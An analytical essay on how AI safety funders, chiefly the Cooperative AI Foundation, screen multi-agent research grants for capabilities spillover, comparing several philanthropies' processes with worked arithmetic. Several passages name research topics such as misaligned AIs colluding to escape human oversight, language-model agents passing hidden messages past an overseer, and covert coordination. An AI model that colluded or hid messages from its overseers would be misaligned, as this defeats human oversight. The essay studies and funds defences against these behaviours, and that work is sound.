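Melting Pot is a set of test scenarios for agents that learn among other agents. In 2023 CAIF paid $134,175 towards a contest that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT ran at that year's NeurIPS conference, using new Melting Pot scenarios. Entrants had to build agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive settings, and the scenarios tested coordination, bargaining and enforcing commitments. The contest attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes.

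This looks fairly safe as a measurement project, but a contest also pays people to build better agents. The grant works out at about $1,150 per team, far less than it would cost to hire one. Reviewers would have needed to judge what 117 teams might invent, which is harder than judging one team's plan.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) hoped the contest would lead to technical progress. It says it created the contest with MIT and Google DeepMind and encouraged researchers to "push the boundaries of multi-agent reinforcement learning". A year later, it introduced its next contest by remarking that contests "have long been a driving force behind AI progress". Because CAIF wants to advance some capabilities faster than others, it has reason to be careful about contests as well as enthusiastic.

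The results of that next contest suggest that the danger is limited. In 2024 entrants used a framework called Concordia to build language-model agents for text-based worlds. Of the 878 submissions, 15 did better than the organisers' best baseline agent. A contest can therefore attract a lot of work without making agents much more capable, although one of the 15 could still contain a method worth copying.

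The scoring rules matter too. If a contest ranks agents against each other, an entrant can rise by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own, so the organisers may end up rewarding spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation discussed this in a July 2026 post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. No public evidence suggests that the 2023 contest had this flaw.

### Negotiation in language models

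Of the seven projects with a possible wider use, CAIF mentions harm only for Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine's $450,000 project. The project aims to produce a benchmark and better algorithms for cooperating in conversation. The algorithms are riskier than the benchmark because they may improve everything a model does in conversation.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) is probably connected to the grant. The paper is about representing other minds as computer code, which is very close to the predictor in the imaginary proposal. The acknowledgments list CAIF among the funders, and also thank colleagues at the laboratories run by Jaques and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Both hold CAIF grants at the University of Washington, so the paper could belong to either project, to both, or to neither in particular.

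The other funders include Amazon, Sony, Microsoft, the chatbot company Character.AI, the delivery company DoorDash, and the American military research agency DARPA. They support the researchers' work in general and may not all care about predicting other agents, but companies and the military clearly have some interest in this area of research.

Someone else might therefore have developed the skill soon anyway, which would reduce both the harm and the good that CAIF's money could do. The grant is easiest to justify if CAIF paid for things that a delivery company or an air force wouldn't, such as measuring how often a model deceives the person it is talking to. CAIF's brief summary doesn't show how the researchers divided the money between the benchmark and the algorithms.

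### Fast adaptation to new teams

Eugene Vinitsky's project at New York University probably has the clearest route to general-capability spillover. He received $150,974 to help agents learn the norms, conventions and preferences of unfamiliar partners after only a few interactions. An AI office assistant that could learn a new team's habits in a morning would be worth a lot of money, and the same method could help it with work that doesn't involve conflicting interests.

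The plan is to create many different strategies that an agent can learn quickly, and to make the agent favour those that have a short description. A standard way of favouring simple explanations is to give one that takes $L$ bits to describe a starting weight of $2^{-L}$. Suppose the agent is trying to work out what its partner is doing. "Always keep agreements" takes 6 bits, say, and "keep three agreements, then break the fourth" takes 10. The agent starts out thinking that the honest explanation is

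$$\frac{2^{-6}}{2^{-10}} = 16$$

times as likely as the treacherous one. After three kept agreements the odds are still 16 to 1, because both explanations predicted exactly what happened. The agent therefore trusts its partner, which is usually right and lets it start cooperating early. But a partner who knows how the agent thinks can earn its trust cheaply and betray it in the fourth round.

CAIF says the researchers will test for this kind of weakness by checking whether the adaptive agent withstands exploitative strategies and can form stable coalitions that benefit their members. The tests use Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players can gain by looking after their own people as well as by conquest. They don't check whether the agent exploits its partners, although learning a stranger's habits quickly could also help it deceive them.

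Under a strict reading of CAIF's neglectedness criterion, this project might have struggled, because commercial developers badly want adaptable agents. It could still reasonably qualify, since a company mostly needs an assistant that adapts to a cooperative user and may never test what happens among rivals. The mixed-motive research is therefore the part most likely to need charitable funding. Others would copy the method for rapid learning.

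### Coercion and spite

Sophia Hatz's project fits the differential progress principle much more closely. CAIF is paying Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala, to develop practical measures of the capabilities that make coercion possible and to model the risks at different capability levels. CAIF acknowledges in the summary that some of these capabilities, such as the ability to make commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation.

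Applying CAIF's principle requires a way to measure dual-use skills, and Hatz's work could supply part of that. The measures would also let a regulator or a company notice when a new model has become much better at making credible threats. A developer could train a model to score highly on them, as with other published tests, but few legitimate companies would want to advertise a high score for coercion.

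Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk concerns propensities. She is studying whether models are more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if their earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with it. She focuses on goals that take other agents' preferences into account, and CAIF gives the example of spite.

Reward alone often can't show which goal a model has learned. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its rival, both an agent that wants to earn as much as possible and one that wants its rival to earn little can do well. A later choice can separate them. Let the agent's satisfaction be its own earnings minus $\alpha$ times its rival's, so that $\alpha$ measures spite. The agent can take £5 and let the rival have £5 as well, or it can take £4 and leave the rival with nothing. It prefers the second option when

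$$4 > 5 - 5\alpha,$$

which means when $\alpha$ is greater than 0.2. A purely selfish agent takes the £5. By giving such choices to models with different training data, a researcher could find out whether the data affected which goal the models acquired.

CAIF wants to use the results to design training that favours cooperative dispositions. A malicious developer could use them to train spiteful agents instead, but spite makes an agent give up money to hurt others, so it has little commercial appeal. The project also isn't meant to make any agent more skilful. Of the 17 grants, this one and Hatz's are the easiest to defend under the principle.

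### Whether the mix changed in 2025

Hatz's and Taylor's projects began in 2025, as did the Stockholm institute's study of the risks that interacting AI agents could pose to international peace. CAIF mentions harm in its summaries of all three projects and in two of its summaries of the other 14. None of the three has an obvious wider use, while seven of the other 14 do.

If the five mentions of harm had fallen at random among the 17 grants, the chance that all three of the 2025 grants would have one is

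$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{17}{3}} = \frac{10}{680} \approx 1.5\%.$$

This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because anyone who searches a small table for patterns is likely to find one. Dividing the grants by the list on which CAIF published them gives a much weaker result. CAIF mentions harm in two of the 12 older summaries and three of the five newer ones. If those five mentions were spread at random across the 17 summaries, at least three would fall in the newer group about 12% of the time. CAIF may also simply have changed how it writes summaries.

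The dates also leave it unclear which grants came through the 2025 call. Only Hatz's definitely did, because the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) calls it the first from the early-career track, which didn't exist before then. Taylor's could have been one of two 2024 proposals still under revision at the end of that year. The Stockholm study is partly meant to raise awareness among diplomats, so it may have reached CAIF by another route. Vinitsky's and Doshi-Velez's projects appear on the newer list but began in 2024.

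The four unpublished grants could also lower the share of 2025 grants that mention harm. If all four are for building agents and none mentions harm, the share would fall from three out of three to three out of seven.

Even if the change is real, a stricter attitude to spillover may not have caused it. The two high-priority areas in the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) 2025 call were evaluating capabilities and evaluating propensities. Hatz's project belongs to the first and Taylor's to the second, so CAIF would have had good reason to choose them even if nobody had asked about risk.

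### Screening, self-selection or priorities

None of the 17 projects looks reckless, and most measure or explain things. Effective screening is one possible explanation. But CAIF also paid for opponent shaping, research on commitment, and agents that adapt quickly to strangers. Any screen must have let dual-use projects through when their expected benefits seemed large enough, which is consistent with CAIF's principle of relative progress.

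The researchers may also have selected themselves. Several recipients knew CAIF before they received a grant. CAIF lists Dorsa Sadigh and Wolfram Barfuss among its seminar speakers in the spring of 2022. Barfuss called his talk "Collective Cooperative Intelligence", and the project CAIF funded the following year has almost the same name. Researchers in this circle would have heard the arguments about dual use, and they probably had little desire to build AI systems that are better at deceiving people.

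Taylor's proposal was especially likely to fit the principle of differential progress, because Taylor is based at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, who argued for the principle at CAIF's seminar, both had ties to the center.

Self-selection is a less convincing explanation for the open calls. Most of the applications in 2024 were out of scope, so people outside the circle evidently applied, and CAIF had to choose among them. Where a grant went to someone CAIF already knew, CAIF may have selected that person itself by inviting them to speak. CAIF helped create the Melting Pot contest, so it certainly didn't wait for an application in that case.

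CAIF's ordinary priorities explain more of the pattern. It prefers mixed-motive problems to teamwork, it avoids research with obvious commercial value, and in 2025 it put evaluation first. A reviewer who applied these preferences without considering spillover would probably have chosen similar projects. Researchers in the field are also drawn to such projects. CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one new fellow who will study how agents coordinate covertly and another who will build agents that probe for collusion.

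CAIF's priorities are the simplest explanation, but they overlap with the screen. CAIF's preference for measuring dual-use skills partly reflects its worry about them. If that worry shaped the list of research areas in the call, it may have influenced the grants even if the risk criterion never changed a decision. Researchers who wanted to make AI systems better at deception would have found no suitable area on the list and wouldn't have applied.

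### Why the rejected proposals matter

The grants alone can't settle how strict the screen is, because very different screens could have produced the same 17. Suppose that a share $r$ of the proposals that were good enough to fund had a possible wider use. The screen rejects a share $s$ of these and none of the others, and CAIF treats all the survivors alike. The share of funded projects with a possible wider use is then

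$$f = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}.$$

The coding above puts $f$ at 7 out of 17, or about 41%. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f}{1-s+fs}.$$

| Share of such proposals the screen rejects ($s$) | Share of such proposals among the good ones ($r$) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 88% |

All three rows fit the grants equally well. In the first row the screen does nothing, and in the last it stops nine out of ten proposals with a possible wider use. The record rules out only a screen that stops all of them. More grants would give a better estimate of $f$, but even a thousand wouldn't show which row is correct without some information about the proposals CAIF turned down.

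The screen might also change projects without rejecting them. For example, a reviewer could have asked Vinitsky to add the test against exploitative partners, or he could have planned it from the start. Only the first draft of his proposal and the reviewers' comments would show which, and CAIF keeps both private. It has good reasons to, since rejected applicants may want to take their ideas elsewhere and reviewers write more frankly in confidence.

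CAIF could protect both groups and still publish how many proposals it rejected only because of their risks, and how many it funded only after changes that reduced a risk. If both numbers were zero for several years, the risk criterion would probably have had little direct effect on CAIF's decisions. Even three or four rejections of otherwise excellent proposals for their risks would be better evidence of a working screen than anything in the 17 summaries.

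## How other AI safety philanthropies screen multi-agent proposals

CAIF keeps its rejections private, but comparing its screen with those of other funders makes it easier to judge. Besides Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, which joined CAIF's 2026 call, several funders accept proposals about AI agents that interact with each other. An outsider can compare these funders on what they tell applicants about capabilities, what they require applicants to answer, who decides, and whether a multi-agent project shows the screen in use. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has the clearest written warning about spillover but hasn't announced a multi-agent grant that would show how it applies the warning. The Foresight Institute has announced several multi-agent grants, and it seeks some gains in capability.

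### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) launched in December 2023 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to the fund's undated *Our grantmaking process*, its managers try to screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks. They are particularly concerned about work that may contribute to "significantly faster AI progress", which would leave less time to prepare for the dangers. They also worry about safety-washing, or making dangerous AI look safe. The fund's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, contains the same warning.

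This covers general-capability spillover more directly than CAIF's question about "more dangerous systems". It doesn't mention deception or coercion, though a large enough risk of either would presumably count. The negotiation proposal would probably pass, because one method for keeping track of long conversations is unlikely to make AI progress significantly faster. But a fund that asks only about large risks will let through many small methods whose effects could add up.

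At ARM Fund, one manager leads the assessment of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which it says is somewhere between 2.5 and 3. It doesn't define the scores, but −5 presumably means the project is harmful.

The arithmetic gives a strong objection a lot of weight. Suppose $n$ managers score a proposal, one of them gives it −5 because of its risks, and the others give it $a$ on average. The overall average is

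$$\frac{(n-1)a-5}{n} = a-\frac{a+5}{n}.$$

If $a$ is 4, the proposal needs at least seven scorers to average above 2.5 and at least ten to average above 3. In a small team, one badly worried manager can therefore stop a project that everyone else likes. A mildly worried manager has much less effect. With five scorers, one who gives 1 instead of 4 lowers the average from 4 to 3.4, and the project still passes. General-capability spillover is more likely to cause mild worry, because it is so hard to predict who will copy a method.

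The screen also has to counter ARM Fund's preference for long shots. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that expects most of its investments to fail and a few to succeed hugely. It acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because investors can't lose more than what they put in, while a bad grant can do active harm.

ARM's description of its process doesn't mention any required question about capabilities, and its grant record doesn't show how it screens for them either. On its *Grants* page, the fund promises detailed announcements of its own grants and meanwhile lists AI safety grants that the same team recommended for an older fund. One gave $200,000 for computing resources to David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge. Computing power can serve almost any research, so a reviewer of that grant had to judge the group more than the method.

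### The Long-Term Future Fund

The older fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The LTFF asked applicants what their project's goal was, how they would know if they had achieved it, what impact the project would have on the world, and how it would lead to that impact.

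In *Grant applications and grand narratives* (July 2023), Elizabeth, who had applied to LTFF and two similar funders, objected to this question. She felt it called for a grand story about reducing existential risk, when she usually wanted money for something narrow, such as testing whether vegans in the effective altruism movement had nutritional problems.

Her complaint is about fairness to modest projects, but it matters for spillover too. The question encourages applicants to describe how far their results might spread, but gives them no reason to mention who else might use them. A narrow proposal is also easier to check. A reviewer can search one experiment for a method that developers would copy, but can check little in a story about making negotiation fairer across the whole economy.

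The Long-Term Future Fund published more of its reasoning than most funders. *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists fictionalised versions of projects that the fund's managers had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. This gives donors a sense of the fund's standards without embarrassing anyone, but readers can't tell from it whether the fund rejected a real multi-agent proposal because of its risks. EA Funds also let successful applicants choose whether it would publish a report on their grant.

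Individual managers made the frankest statements about capabilities. In 2023 a potential donor publicly told LTFF that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 if not for the theory that AI safety is really a front for advancing AI capabilities. One manager, speaking personally, answered that nobody could promise a donation would do more good than harm. The manager doubted that anyone could be more than 60% or 70% sure that an action would improve the long-term future. The most obvious way for the fund's projects to backfire, the manager said, was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The manager guessed that LTFF was more careful about this than other large funders with similar aims, but thought a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding spillover could probably do better alone. The manager also admitted that LTFF hadn't kept good track of its harmful grants and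 couldn't have listed its ten worst.

A second manager defended safety research in general, arguing that when people from the AI safety community had advanced capabilities, they had nearly always been trying to. The manager saw one exception, applied work on training language models with human ratings of their answers, which helped make chatbots commercially viable. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it perhaps ten times as much as research that helps by accident, so safety projects should add little to what capabilities researchers already do.

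If the guess is roughly right, this is reassuring about the average grant, but much less so about the rare method that every developer adopts. Spillover screens exist mainly to catch such methods, and the manager's own exception is one of them.

Applicants also complained about poor communication. In comments on a 2023 grant report by the Long-Term Future Fund, one asked whether the managers had told people that their applications were on hold. The fund was unsure of its income and had paused about the bottom 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. Another applicant had applied in April and emailed twice in four months without an answer. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Applicants who hear nothing for months can't tell whether the fund is short of money or worried about misuse.

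In August 2026 the managers decided to step back and closed the fund instead of handing over its name. The main reason, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, was that LTFF's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". If so, any skill the managers had at spotting spillover left with them, except for what they had written down.

EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and about $1 million to start. The launch post describes the funding as tolerant of failure but doesn't mention screening proposals for capabilities spillover. EA Funds promises quarterly reports with sample explanations of what the fund supported and why, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. These explanations will show how the new team weighs spillover only if they include its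 doubts about the projects it funded.

### Large calls and short applications

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Two of its favourite areas concern several AI systems at once. One is testing whether misaligned AIs could collude to escape human oversight. The other includes messages between language models with hidden meanings. For example, two sellers' agents might agree on a minimum price through remarks about the weather.

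Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy's staff aimed to respond within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent in research plans, a timeline and a budget. The main text of the call has no question about misuse or faster AI progress, though the detailed requirements for each area are on a separate page. Open Philanthropy says it would discuss its biggest concerns with applicants for larger grants, so staff could raise spillover then.

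Choosing which topics to fund is part of the screening, as it is at CAIF. Research on detecting hidden messages is mostly useful to people who want to oversee AI systems, although studying when models hide messages also teaches researchers how to make them do it.

Some of the other areas carry a more obvious risk of general-capability spillover. For example, to make a model's thinking readable, the call invites methods for training a language model that is very weak in a single pass through its network but much stronger when it reasons at length in words. A developer who doesn't care about readability would still want to know how to get much stronger performance from long reasoning. A reviewer has to read the method closely to tell how much of the gain depends on the safety feature, and 300 words leave little room to describe a method.

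Open Philanthropy admits that it leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. This is a drawback for applicants with unusual ideas, but it probably helps Open Philanthropy screen for spillover, because an expert is more likely to recognise a technique that companies would copy.

The AI Safety Fund supports a clearer multi-agent example, a University of Toronto project on how sanctions emerge and regulate behaviour among language-model agents. The ability to punish also makes threats credible, and CAIF warned applicants in its 2025 call about the downside risks of similar research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the project in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The announcement mentions only a rigorous review of more than 100 proposals, so it is unclear whether anyone asked the Toronto team about threats.

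### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on individuals, named or anonymous, more than any other funder discussed here. It organises grants funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, and expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. An application normally needs approval from a Speculator, someone Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts to make small early grants, before Recommenders assess it. In its 2026 announcement, SFF warns applicants that Recommenders change from round to round and may disagree with their predecessors. The announcement has no rule on capabilities and doesn't name a multi-agent project.

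The Survival and Flourishing Fund's earlier application form, *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asks for a plan for impact in one to three sentences and a longer attachment on the organisation's history and plans. It has no question about harm, but it does ask which funders have turned down the same work, invites applicants to guess why, and asks which past supporters are conspicuously absent this time. These questions are useful for a spillover screen because an SFF evaluator could learn that another fund had rejected a project as dangerous and ask for the reasons, provided that the applicant knew them and was honest.

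Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, has since built a larger platform based on SFF's method of dividing up money. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expects funders to give away $15–25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 23 October. ARM and the closing LTFF are each putting in about $2 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how much money to give based on each one's rankings. The application's four required parts cover the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Habryka warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, but none of the required parts covers what might go wrong.

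Nobody on the platform can block a grant that another funder wants to make. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority, and it also means that the most optimistic evaluator can matter more than all the others. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round. Suppose each had a 20% chance of overlooking a danger and ranking the project highly, and they made their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one would do so is

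$$1-0.8^7 \approx 0.79.$$

Under ARM's scoring, the other six evaluators could easily have outvoted the mistaken one. On Lightcone Commons, the project gets money if any funder follows that evaluator far enough down the list. ARM can still apply its own screen to its $2 million, but it can't stop other funders from supporting projects it rejects.

The real chance is probably lower, because the mistakes wouldn't be independent. Habryka wants evaluators to read and attack each other's reasoning, and funders can read the arguments before they commit money. The seven include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are unlikely to ignore a gain in capabilities. They have no veto, but their warnings could change a funder's mind.

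Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. They earn nothing directly for talking others out of a bad grant, though a reputation for good warnings may bring in more money later. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the seven evaluators, worries in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the platform could damage evaluators' ability to think clearly. He is less worried now because this didn't happen to him at SFF, which he credits with shutting out people who try to game its process.

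Evaluators may also have personal ties to applicants. Lightcone waived its fees on LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed this but thought fees were the smaller issue, because evaluators in such a small field will often be choosing among friends and former colleagues. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable if people acknowledge it. Few enough people are involved that one person, Caleb Parikh, ran LTFF, manages ARM, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. If he has a blind spot about some training method, it could affect an applicant at all four.

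### The Foresight Institute's case for more capability

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, treats some of what CAIF would call a risk as a benefit. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security describes a past grant for game environments with complicated social situations, in which researchers would train agents. The environments were meant to enable "both safety and capabilities research on cooperation". Anyone could use such environments to train agents for other purposes.

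Like Foresight, CAIF wants progress on cooperative capabilities, as its Melting Pot contest showed. But CAIF, at least in principle, weighs that progress against progress on dual-use skills, while Foresight relies on safeguards inside each project.

Foresight gives priority to projects that protect vulnerable participants, prevent unhealthy concentrations of influence, and include robust defences against collusion, deception and manipulation. The negotiation team would benefit from explaining how a seller could defend itself against the predictor. CAIF's general guidelines for 2025 don't ask for anything as specific, so Foresight's written priorities are arguably stronger against dual-use spillover, though they include no comparable safeguard against the record-keeping trick.

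Foresight's general criteria don't either. In the Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), reviewers consider how much a project would reduce existential risk, whether it can make progress within one to three years, how well it fits the programme, whether the team can do the work, and whether it is "high-risk, high-reward". Risk here seems to mean the chance that a speculative idea won't work, which can count in a proposal's favour, whereas CAIF uses the word for possible harms, which count against a proposal.

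The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closes on 31 October 2026, gives the reasoning behind this attitude. Foresight wants a multipolar world, in which no single model, company or government holds all the power, to "become more capable while staying safe". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many agents already work together across many systems, so safety research has to deal with groups of agents.
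2. Putting all alignment and oversight in the hands of one institution would create dangers of its own.
3. The alternative is for agents and people to monitor each other, which they can do only if they can coordinate well.
4. Anything that makes cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier.
5. Researchers should therefore build the safeguards into the same structures that let agents cooperate.

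The third step matters most. If good coordination keeps a world of many agents safe, a funder that avoids every gain in coordination also gives up that protection. Ten weak agents can't check a powerful one unless they can share what they see and agree on a response. CAIF's principle allows for this too, but a reviewer who thinks only about spillover could easily forget it.

Foresight suggests work on one such structure, "boundaries", an idea from Andrew Critch, who had doubted the safety value of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents with very different values may never agree on what is best overall, but they might agree to leave certain things alone. In the machine-part negotiation, both agents could treat two boundaries as fixed: neither reads the other's private price limit, and either can walk away. The seller then has a protected fallback however good the buyer's predictor is.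 Critch calls boundaries Schelling points, which are solutions people can settle on without discussion because they stand out.

Foresight also requires grantees to publish their code, data and outputs as open source. Its earlier programme was less strict, preferring open sharing unless a project needed confidentiality. The requirement rules out one of the simplest precautions, publishing test results but keeping the trained predictor private. A team that accidentally discovers the record-keeping trick would also have to publish it.

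Yet openness could help coercive skills cancel out, because both sides would have them. In the earlier example, the sellers' average gain fell from £5 to £1.40 when only buyers had the predictor. If sellers could download it too, and this brought the price back to £90 with 70% of negotiations still ending in a deal, each side would gain an average of £7 (70% of £10), which is more than the £5 sellers gained when nobody had the predictor.

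In practice, a large company will probably install the new version within a week, while a small workshop may never hear of it. Openness also doesn't limit general-capability spillover. It might make AI developers more equal, but they would all move faster, which is what worries ARM. Foresight's policy will alarm readers who agree with ARM that time is the scarcest resource, though readers who are more afraid of concentrated power may accept faster progress in order to spread that power more widely.

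Foresight's staff make a first selection, and technical advisers assess the strong proposals. Applicants can let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, where another funder may support proposals it declines. The review takes about three months after the deadline, so nobody can yet tell how Foresight will apply the new wording.

Foresight Institute's older grants include research on detecting collusion in large groups of agents from limited observations of their behavior. It has also funded work on agents that cooperate better and have less tendency to disempower others. Another project tests whether agents can hide messages from an overseer and how they exploit each other in negotiations. Chandler Smith of CAIF is among the grantees. CAIF could have funded several of these projects under its own principle, so the difference in the two funders' language may have less effect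 on which projects they choose than on what happens to the results.

### Case-by-case judgement and written rules

None of these funders publishes a multi-agent decision that turned on capabilities spillover. The table sets out what they do make public.

| Funder | Written position on capabilities | What applicants have to explain | Who decides | Multi-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Fund | Screens out work that may make AI progress significantly faster | Not stated in its account of the process | Fund managers, by average score | None announced in detail |
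| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Managers' personal statements | Goal and path to impact | Fund managers | None in the fictionalised cases can serve as evidence |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | None in the main text | The project in 300 words, then plans and budget | Staff | Collusion and hidden messages, as topics |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None in the 2026 announcement | Plan for impact and earlier refusals, on the older form | Speculators, then Recommenders | None named |
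| Foresight Institute | Wants capability and safety to grow together | How the work makes multi-agent settings safer | Staff and technical advisers | Game environments for safety and capabilities research |

Grantmakers' reliance on private information is a common argument for leaving such decisions to judgement, but it is a weak one for capabilities spillover. A grantmaker may know that an applicant has treated colleagues badly and be unable to put that in a public report. To judge spillover, though, a reviewer mainly needs to understand the method, which is in the proposal. The LTFF manager who answered the donor in 2023 remarked that non-public information usually isn't very useful for judging capabilities risks.

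Flexibility is a better argument for relying on reviewers' judgment. A written ban on new training methods would block the collusion detector if the researchers had to train it, and would allow the record-keeping trick if it needed no training. A good reviewer would approve the detector and reject the trick. This argument depends on how often reviewers are that good and how bad their mistakes are.

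Suppose a funder receives 100 promising proposals, 20 of which would do more harm than good. The ban stops 18 of the harmful projects but also 30 of the 80 good ones. Reviewers without a rule stop only 12 harmful projects, but they lose just 4 good ones. If a good project is worth 1 unit and a harmful one costs $h$ units, the funder achieves $50-2h$ with the ban and $76-8h$ with judgement. The ban is better when

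$$h > \frac{26}{6} \approx 4.3.$$

The LTFF manager feared that one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out the benefit of all the good ones, which would put $h$ far above 4.3. A value that high would seem to favour strict rules if the ban catches nearly all the harmful projects, as the numbers assume. But people can write rules only against dangers they have thought of. If the ban stopped no more harmful projects than the reviewers did, it would be worse at any value of $h$, because it would still block more good ones.

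Rules are fairer to applicants because they are more predictable. A researcher who reads ARM's warning knows to address whether the work could speed up AI progress, though not how much speedup would be too much. An SFF applicant has to guess what a changing group of Recommenders will think. But applicants can also learn to write proposals that satisfy a rule without changing the research. That is harder when nobody knows the rule, though applicants can still tailor proposals to the published opinions of well-known evaluators.

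Case-by-case judgement does worst on accountability. A person who later ran EA Funds agreed with some critics that several LTFF grants from April 2019 weren't good, but declined to say which ones, to avoid hurting the recipients. That was considerate, but it meant donors couldn't check whether the fund had learned the right lesson. The same discretion would hide a series of bad decisions about spillover.

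A funder can leave evidence of how it screens proposals while keeping its judgement flexible. ARM's managers already write assessments and give scores, so they could each score a proposal twice, once for its benefits alone and once after subtracting possible harm. ARM could then publish how many proposals passed its threshold on the first score but failed on the second, without naming applicants.

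## The 2026 joint call and its exclusion of capability advancement

Unlike CAIF's 2025 call, the joint call of June 2026 explicitly excludes research that mainly makes AI agents more capable. CAIF, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA are offering up to $10 million in total, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Researchers could request up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused investigation, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project, with one or two years to complete the work. Applications closed on 8 August.

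Every project must concern multi-principal settings, because the funders think that making each agent safe won't make a large population of agents safe. Suppose 200 companies each tell their buying agent to stock up on a machine part when its price rises by 5%. The instruction is sensible for any one company, but a 5% rise could trigger all 200 agents, and their purchases could push the price up further and cause a shortage.

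In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders describe four research areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: simulated worlds in which agents built on the most advanced models interact for long periods, with realistic tools, memory and budgets.
- The science of agent networks: how the properties of individual agents affect the whole population, and when a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
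- Agent infrastructure: stress-testing and strengthening the existing systems through which agents identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
- Oversight and control: keeping large populations of deployed agents safe.

### What the capability clause covers

The call has ten ineligible topics, which CAIF also lists on its site in *Out-of-Scope Topics*. One is "capability advancement", which covers work that aims primarily to increase "the individual or collective capabilities of AI agents" and has no clear safety motivation.

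Researchers could get around CAIF's 2025 rule on shared rewards by giving each agent its own reward. The word "collective" in the new clause closes this gap by covering projects whether or not the agents share a reward. A project that aims to get ten agents to write software faster together needs a clear safety reason.

The clause also mentions "general cooperative capabilities", which is a much bigger change for CAIF. Under its original funding principle, CAIF sought progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones, so a general gain in cooperation was the goal. Under the joint call, such a gain isn't enough by itself to qualify for funding. For example, CAIF's earlier grant to help agents adapt quickly to new teams would now need a clear safety reason too. Such a reason may be easy to find, since failures of cooperation can be dangerous. The funders also don't say how clear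 it has to be.

A second sentence in the clause makes a proposal ineligible, "regardless of framing", if its main product is better performance at some task and its safety analysis is also "secondary or post hoc".

| Primary contribution | Safety analysis | Result under this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A system that performs better at a task | Secondary or post hoc | Out of scope |
| A system that performs better at a task | Central from the start | Not excluded |
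| A measurement, a theory or a test environment | Either | Not excluded |

Without the middle row, the clause would exclude some safety tools, such as a more accurate collusion detector, because they are also systems that perform better at a task.

"Secondary" and "post hoc" are different faults. A safety analysis is secondary if a team plans one small safety test from the beginning but spends 95% of its budget on making agents faster. If a team instead builds a faster agent, notices that it cheats and then studies the cheating for a year, the analysis is post hoc. The clause treats both cases the same way, although the second team might learn more about safety.

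Unlike CAIF's earlier principle, the new clause doesn't mention deception or coercion. A project with a genuine safety purpose would pass even if it made its agents better at bluffing. The call still addresses dual use, but mainly in its research areas, where the funders ask for commitment methods that reduce downside risks and for defences against threats.

The clause also does little about capabilities spillover, because it concerns a project's main aim and spillover is a side effect. For example, the record-keeping technique from the negotiation proposal would be a by-product and wouldn't change the project's primary contribution. The clause is much better suited to catching capability research that applicants present as safety research.

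The negotiation proposal would probably fail anyway, because the call also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers evaluate the agents only alone or in pairs. The team could fix this by testing the predictor in a market of several hundred agents and measuring the effect on sellers as a group. That would be a better safety study, but it would still include the same technique.

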